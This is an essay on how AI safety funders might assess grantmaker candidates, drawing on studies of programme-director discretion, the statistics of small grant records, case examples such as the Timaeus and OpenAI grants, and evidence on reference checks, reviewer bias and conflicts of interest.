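ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds new energy technology, also lets its programme directors overrule the experts who review proposals. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with a portfolio based on peer review. The directors tended to fund proposals that the experts disagreed about, and they seemed to prefer ones that reviewers had described as creative. These choices didn't significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance.

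This result supports giving grantmakers some freedom, but it doesn't show that the directors found better research. ARPA-E hopes for technology that transforms the energy industry, and short-term results may not measure that well. The projects it turned down have no ARPA-E results to compare with those of funded projects. Goldstein and Kearney released the study as a working paper without peer review, and they disclose that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

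Staff discretion did worse at NIH. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied a prestigious fellowship for early-career scientists. Reviewers score the applications, and NIH staff then have some discretion over who gets an award. Peer review predicted whether applicants would go on to independent research careers, and the quality of their science, better than staff discretion did.

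They also warn about regression discontinuity, a method economists often use to study funding. It compares people just above a cut-off score with people just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise nearly the same. The comparison can mislead if staff pick promising people from below the line and pass over others above it. An AI safety funder would have the same problem if it compared people who narrowly passed its work test with people who narrowly failed but whom a manager hired anyway.

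The two studies don't necessarily conflict. ARPA-E wants unusual technology, while the NIH study measured fellows' success as independent scientists. Reviewers who are successful scientists themselves may be well placed to judge who will succeed. NIH staff may also depart from the reviewers' ranking to serve their institute's priorities, which may not help the fellows' careers.

Both studies compare staff discretion in general with peer review. They don't measure how much the quality of choices varies between programme managers, which is what matters for hiring. They do suggest that a funder shouldn't be impressed merely because a candidate overruled the experts, and should ask what the candidate saw that the experts had missed.

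Some grantmakers make little use of the freedom they are given. The US National Science Foundation used to let its programme staff make small exploratory grants without the normal peer review. According to the Good Science Project, an evaluation based on citations, expert interviews and a survey found the programme highly successful. Yet staff spent only about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget on these grants, when they could have spent up to 5%. A candidate who has had similar freedom may also have used little of it, so it is worth asking what they did with it.

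### Why twenty grants are weak evidence

Suppose one grant in twenty becomes a major success. Someone who makes 20 independent grants then has a 36% chance of having no major successes ($0.95^{20}$). A grantmaker with twice that success rate still has a 12% chance of having none ($0.9^{20}$).

The last column of the table assumes that the funder started out thinking the candidate was equally likely to be either kind of grantmaker.

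| Major successes in 20 grants | Chance for an ordinary grantmaker | Chance for one twice as good | Chance that this candidate is the better kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 12% | 25% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 42% |
| 2 | 19% | 29% | 60% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 32% | 81% |

A single major success is therefore slight evidence that the candidate is the ordinary kind, though in an interview it will probably sound like evidence that they are better than that. Comparing two candidates doesn't help much. If each has made 20 grants, the better grantmaker will have more major successes 61% of the time, the same number 21% of the time, and fewer 17% of the time. With 100 grants each, the better one would have more about 89% of the time, but few candidates will have made that many.

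Luck also produces some impressive records when many people make grants. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made an average of about 15 grants each. If each had made exactly 15 and had ordinary judgment, about four would still have two or more major successes.

The credit for Manifund's most celebrated grant is hard to divide. In August 2023 four regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to Timaeus, a new interpretability group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. Manifund calculates that if the regrants had been shares in a company, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, which is more than the whole regranting programme has cost.

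One large success can justify a programme that expects most of its grants to achieve little. It is weaker evidence of the four people's skill, because they didn't decide independently. Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus, and Manifund says that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money because of his endorsement. Following Hubinger may have been sensible, but it required a different skill from the one he used.

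The 53-fold return also measures success by what another funder later paid. Manifund thinks that Hubinger's and Kidd's public comments probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so an endorsement can help bring about the funding that later seems to confirm it. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* makes a more modest claim, that its regrantors were the first to fund Timaeus but not its biggest funders, and that their money let it start months earlier. That earlier start may matter a great deal in AI safety, but it is worth less than the whole organisation.

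### MATS, Theorem and OpenAI

Funders often illustrate good judgment with a single grant, such as Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the student project that became MATS. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has used it to show that some of the organization's most important grantees didn't look important at first. The example supports making speculative grants, but it is weak evidence of anyone's foresight. If nobody could see how well the project would do, whoever recommended it may have made a sensible small bet without special insight.

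Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, so Berger also had many to choose his example from. If it had made 200 grants with ordinary judgment and one in twenty had become a major success, it would still have about ten stories like this one. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish, so the public examples may leave out some of Coefficient's best work as well as its failures.

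It is also hard to know what would have happened to MATS without the grant. AI safety had few donors in 2019, so the students might have struggled to find the money elsewhere. But they had already decided such a programme should exist, and might have run a smaller version and applied again a year later. MATS also became successful only after years of work by its staff, and the person who recommended the first grant can't take credit for that work.

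The case for Mendel's role in Theorem is stronger, because its founders credit his grant with raising their ambitions. They may be generous to someone who gave them $1 million, but they are best placed to know. Still, an interviewer should ask what the grant achieved for safety. As evidence of success, Mendel says that Theorem was the first company of its kind to get into Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, and that investors gave it one of the highest valuations in its group. These are good signs for a business. Mendel hopes that formal verification will make software easier to defend and discourage AI systems from cheating on their tasks, but investors could value Theorem highly without caring about either.

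Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is harder to assess, because people who know the facts still disagree about whether it was a mistake. Open Philanthropy argued at the time that most of the benefit would come from a partnership through which it could influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

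Critics say anyone should have expected OpenAI to put profit ahead of safety once enough money was at stake. They think the influence achieved little, because the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 but couldn't keep him out. In their view, the grant also made OpenAI look more responsible than it was and encouraged people worried about AI to work there. The money may also have sped up OpenAI's research, since it was nearly as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2017. Some critics also point to personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

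Defenders reply that $30 million may have been a reasonable price for a seat on the board of what became a leading AI company. When the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would stay out, and if he had, many people would now judge the grant differently. One defender thinks the real mistake came later, when people concerned about safety lost their places on the board. Another argues that the people who spent years building OpenAI's models sped the company up far more than the money did. Critics can answer that the grant encouraged some of those people to work there.

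A commenter under Muehlhauser's 2026 post thought the grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and wanted Coefficient to reflect publicly on what had gone wrong. Such a review would help funders judge the people involved, because the grant depended on several separate decisions. Someone could have been right to seek influence over OpenAI but wrong about the price, or could have negotiated good terms and then failed to protect them. If a candidate has a disputed grant like this on their record, the funder should read the original recommendation to see how the candidate expected the grant to fail, and ask what they did when trouble first appeared.

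### A small budget for finalists

Most candidates will never have been recommenders or regrantors, but a funder can run its own short trial. It could give five finalists $50,000 each to grant over three months, alongside their current jobs. The $250,000 total is about 0.6% of the $40 million or more that each grantmaker on Coefficient's technical team expected to handle in 2025.

The finalists could spend half the money on a shared set of applications, which would make their choices easier to compare, and half on projects they find themselves. Before each grant, they would write down why they expected it to work, what could go wrong, and what they expected to see by the end of the trial. They would also list the projects they turned down and explain why, since public records such as Manifund's show only the grants that went ahead.

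With so few grants, the funder should ignore major successes and grade the finalist's reasons, using several graders whose opinions differ. It can also interview the applicants, including those who were rejected. They will know whether the finalist understood the research, asked useful questions and improved the project.

The applicants are real people, so the funder should pay them for their time and keep a veto over grants that could do harm. It should tell the finalists about the veto in advance and record each use. A finalist who proposes a dangerous project hasn't necessarily failed, but one who doesn't change their plans after hearing a good objection has shown a weakness that the funder would otherwise have discovered only after hiring them.

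## Reference checks in a small field

A funder that runs a small trial can ask the applicants what they thought of each finalist. In a reference check, it can ask the same question of people who have known the candidate for years. A former supervisor may have watched the candidate choose a research problem, spend eight months on it and then give it up, which work tests are too short to show.

### Whom to ask

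Candidates choose their own named referees, so almost anyone can produce good references. If a candidate has worked closely with ten people and three of them admire the candidate's judgment, those three will be on the list. A funder that picked three of the ten at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting all three admirers.

Referees also tend to be kind. Suppose 90% of them would praise a good candidate and 70% would praise a poor one. If the funder initially thought the candidate was equally likely to be good or poor, one referee's praise raises the chance that the candidate is good only from 50% to 56%. A lukewarm reference lowers it to 25%.

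In a field with only a few dozen grantmakers, the person hiring can usually think of someone who has worked with the candidate but isn't listed as a reference. Talking to that person informally provides a view from someone the candidate didn't choose, and people may speak more freely in private than in a letter. But a candidate who doesn't know about the conversation can't correct a mistake in it, and their current employer may learn that they are looking for another job. It would be fairer to tell candidates that the funder will talk to people they didn't list, let them name anyone who mustn't know about the application, and give them a chance to answer serious criticism.

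A mentor on a training programme who has supervised 20 people can say where the candidate ranks among them, and can't rank everyone first. The funder should ask how many people the ranking covers and what it measures. If ability follows a bell curve, the second best of 20 people is on average 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of five is 1.16 above it. Someone may also come first by carrying out the mentor's plan quickly, without ever having chosen a research question.

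Coefficient Giving has also paid people to suggest candidates. During its 2026 hiring round, Lawsen offered his readers $5,000 for referring anyone it hired, about 4% of the lowest starting salary in its technical round. The bonus makes sense when qualified applicants are scarce, since the person referred still has to pass the tests. But it depends on the hire, not on how well the person does the job, so a referee who stands to collect it should say so.

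Referrals helped Open Philanthropy find strong applicants in 2018, but that doesn't show whether referred people make better grantmakers. To find out, a funder would have to compare them with people it hired through open competition, and a team that hires three or four people a year won't have enough people in either group for a long time.

### What the referee saw and what the referee heard

A referee who says "She has excellent taste" may have watched the candidate abandon a project two months before anyone else saw why it would fail, or may be repeating what two friends said. The funder should ask how the referee knows, and record firsthand observations separately from secondhand opinions.

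Good first-hand evidence describes what the candidate chose to work on, what else they could have done, and what they knew at the time. It might also include how long they stayed with a weak project after the first bad result, or what they did when a colleague found a flaw in their favourite idea.

Referees can only report on choices the candidate was free to make. A research assistant who carries out a supervisor's plan may design experiments very well, but the supervisor will have little to say about how the assistant chooses problems. Someone who knows the candidate only from conferences and online posts can describe the candidate's opinions, but the funder could learn those from an interview.

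Research on hiring suggests that references are modestly useful. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary put the validity of reference checks at 0.26, about half its figure for structured interviews, and 0.26 may be too high. If it is right, and references correlate at 0.2 with a structured interview whose validity is 0.42, adding references with the best weighting would improve validity slightly, from 0.42 to about 0.46.

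A funder can probably make reference checks more useful by asking every referee the same questions and scoring the answers on a common scale. A reference call is an interview about someone else, and planned questions make ordinary interviews more predictive. Using the same questions would also stop a hiring manager from accepting a general impression from a famous researcher while asking everyone else for examples.

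### Li's study of expertise and bias

People who know a candidate's work well can judge it better, but they may also want the candidate to succeed. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured both effects among scientists who review NIH applications. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a long working draft of the same study, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. The estimates below come from the draft unless stated otherwise.

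Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. To avoid this, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members of NIH committees serve for four years, while temporary members join when the committee needs them. The two groups have similar publication records, but permanent members have more influence, partly because each gives the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while a temporary member does this for one or two.

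Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists who apply for these grants have often nearly finished some of the research, so she matched each application's title to papers the applicant published within a year of the review, then counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

One more permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. After Li accounted for the quality of the application, an advantage of 0.5 points remained, which she interprets as bias. An application would have needed to be about a quarter of a standard deviation better to gain as much.

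Close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. For an applicant with one close reviewer, each extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points if that reviewer was temporary and 1.09 points if permanent.

This knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than the bias harmed them. Li estimated that if committees had ignored closeness to permanent members, 2.7% of funding decisions would have changed and the funded research would have earned 2–3% fewer citations. Her published article concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in quality from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%.

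### How far Li's result applies to references

NIH bars an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues from both the discussion and the vote, so the reviewers Li counts as close have used the applicant's research but haven't worked with the applicant. NIH would bar most of a job candidate's referees. They know much more about the candidate than someone who has cited a paper, and they probably care more about the outcome. We can't tell from Li's estimates whether knowledge of the candidate or concern for the outcome grows faster as the relationship gets closer.

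Li's results for first-time applicants were too imprecise to show whether closeness to a reviewer helped them. She suggests that a reviewer who cites a newcomer's paper may know the senior author's work rather than the newcomer's. A funder has the same problem when a well-known researcher recommends a junior candidate because of a paper that someone else supervised.

Closeness had a larger effect on whether an application won funding than on its score. Li takes this as a sign that reviewers are more likely to act on their bias when it could decide the outcome. If referees behave the same way, the funder should collect references before anyone knows that the candidate is one of two finalists.

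Li measured a bias among reviewers towards work close to their own. A referee who works on interpretability may sincerely believe that a candidate who shares their enthusiasm for it has better taste. At NIH, this kind of favouritism affects one grant, worth $1.7 million on average, but in hiring it can affect every grant the candidate goes on to recommend.

Li's draft also models how much bias a decision-maker can tolerate. A reviewer who gains personally from a "yes" will recommend anything that falls short of the committee's standard by less than that gain. Suppose candidates' ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the referee knows the candidate's ability exactly, and the funder could instead hire someone with an ability of 70. A referee with a bias of 20 points recommends everyone above 50. These candidates average 75, so the funder should follow the recommendation. If the bias is 40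 points, the referee recommends everyone above 30, and the average falls to 65, so the funder should ignore the recommendation. The most bias the funder can tolerate here is 30 points.

A funder can use a biased reference if it has some idea of how good a candidate must be for the referee to recommend them. It could ask how many people the referee has recommended for similar jobs in the past two years, and whether the referee turned anyone down.

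### Shared opinions

Referees in a small field may make the same mistakes, because they read the same posts, attend the same workshops and tell each other who is good. Suppose that $n$ referees are equally accurate and that the errors of any two correlate at $r$. Averaging their opinions then reduces error only as much as this number of independent opinions would:

$$\text{independent opinions} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

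Six referees whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.6)$, or 1.5 independent opinions.

| Referees | Errors unrelated | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

If referees' errors have a correlation of 0.6, any number of referees are worth at most 1.67 independent opinions, which is fewer than two referees with unrelated errors would provide. If the funder wants six references, three from each of two unconnected groups would be worth about 2.7 independent opinions, compared with 1.5 for six from the same group.

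The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI safety referees. The correlation is probably highest when referees repeat hearsay. If five people praise a candidate because they all read the same compliment from a famous researcher, the funder has only one opinion and should call the researcher. People who worked with the candidate on different projects will share fewer errors, even if they are friends.

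Referees can also have the same view of what good research looks like. Given the dispute over conceptual work, a candidate who has worked with both conceptual and empirical researchers should have a referee from each group. If a candidate has worked with only one group, there may be nobody in the other who has seen them make a decision, and a stranger's guess wouldn't replace a reference from someone who has.

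Some people are also much better judges than others. Li found that, even after allowing for luck, the worst quarter to third of NIH committees were less likely to fund better applications than worse ones. A funder could keep its references and check a few years later whose praise had been accurate. Lawsen already does something similar with technical experts, gradually learning when he can take someone's answer "as gospel".

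### Conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving funds much of the field, so many of the people who know a candidate's work depend on its funding. If half of all potential referees worked for its grantees, and each candidate chose three referees without regard to this, only one candidate in eight would have no referee who worked for a grantee.

These referees may hesitate to criticise someone who could soon decide whether to renew their grant, and they may like the idea of having a friend at the funder. The conflict of interest can also hurt a candidate. If someone with good taste has argued that a referee's favourite agenda was a waste of money, the referee may remember this as poor judgment.

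Funders already have ways of handling conflicts of interest when they make grants. NIH excludes people with close ties. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to a reply under *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, recommenders disclose possible conflicts at the start of a round, and the other recommenders vote on whether to recuse them. The Long-Term Future Fund's early system was less formal. Fund managers described possible conflicts, their own or a colleague's, in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote. If that manager's vote had affected the outcome, the fund described the conflict in its public explanation of the grant, sometimes adding an assessment from someone with less of a conflict.

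Asking referees to disclose their ties seems better than excluding those who have them, because a funder that excluded everyone with a tie to the candidate would have nobody left who had seen the candidate work. The funder can ask each referee whether they receive its money, have an application pending or expect to work with the candidate. Someone who doesn't handle the referee's grants should phone the referee, and the funder should promise not to show the notes to the candidate.

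If the funder hires the candidate, a colleague should handle applications from the people who gave references. This matters more at Coefficient now that fewer people check each grant.

### Reputation and elite credentials

Critics think AI safety funders already rely too much on reputation. Plex complains that when Manifund chooses regrantors, it gives too much weight to whether they are "high profile" and too little to whether they understand why particular work would reduce risk. Plex also thinks Schmidt Sciences limits itself to academics with good credentials, few of whom understand the hardest parts of the problem.

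Jenna Parr, a commenter, claimed that Muehlhauser's four examples of early-career hires all went to Harvard or Oxford. This is weak evidence of the same habit at Coefficient, because Muehlhauser picked the examples himself. Another commenter worried that Coefficient might be focusing too much on prestige.

References can make this problem worse, because they favour people who already know the right researchers. One applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that they had no references because they knew few people in the research community. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a specialist in human intelligence amplification said they had messaged a couple of people to ask whether it was worth applying and heard nothing back. Li told the American Economic Association that talented people may avoid a field if it looks like an "old boys club". Her estimate of the benefits of closeness doesn't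 include this effect, because people who never enter a field don't submit applications.

Reputation can also seem a better guide than it is. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated version of Li and Agha's 2015 paper, points out that if scientists at elite institutions generally produce more highly cited work, a funder could seem good at choosing projects by rewarding institutional rank, without reading any applications. Similarly, a funder that hired only from famous research groups might get good grantmakers and credit its reference checks. To learn whether the checks helped, it would have to compare candidates from the same group.

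Still, even plex thinks the best available way to judge AI safety work is to ask people with very good strategic and technical understanding. That supports asking people who know the work, whether or not they are famous. A former labmate who argued with the candidate every week may know more than the professor whose name is on the paper.

To limit the effect of reputation, the funder could grade the work test before calling any referees. If a reference then changes the funder's mind about a candidate, the funder should write down which fact was responsible. "Three people I respect rate him highly" would not be enough, because it is not a fact about the candidate's judgment.

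Candidates without connections in the field need a different kind of reference. The funder could accept a reference from someone in another field who supervised their research, or ask a researcher to spend a few hours talking with the candidate about their past work. The researcher's opinion would be based on evidence, although from only one conversation.

### Questions that reveal taste

The interviewer could ask the referee about a project the candidate argued against and what happened to it. A useful answer includes the candidate's reason, which the interviewer can compare with what actually went wrong.

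The interviewer can also ask which of their own projects the candidate stopped, and who first suggested stopping. Asking when the first bad result came in helps too, because a referee who has to put events in order is less likely to turn them into a neat story about good judgment. The interviewer can then ask what the referee did differently because of the candidate's advice. If colleagues trusted the candidate's taste, that advice should have changed at least one of their plans.

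To get criticism, the interviewer could ask when the candidate was last wrong about something important and how the referee found out. If the referee has worked with the candidate for two years and can't think of an example, they either weren't paying attention or are protecting the candidate.

All these answers need to be compared with a base rate. If 70% of the projects in a research group stall, someone who argues against every project will be right 70% of the time. So the interviewer should also ask which projects the candidate defended when others had doubts, and how those turned out.
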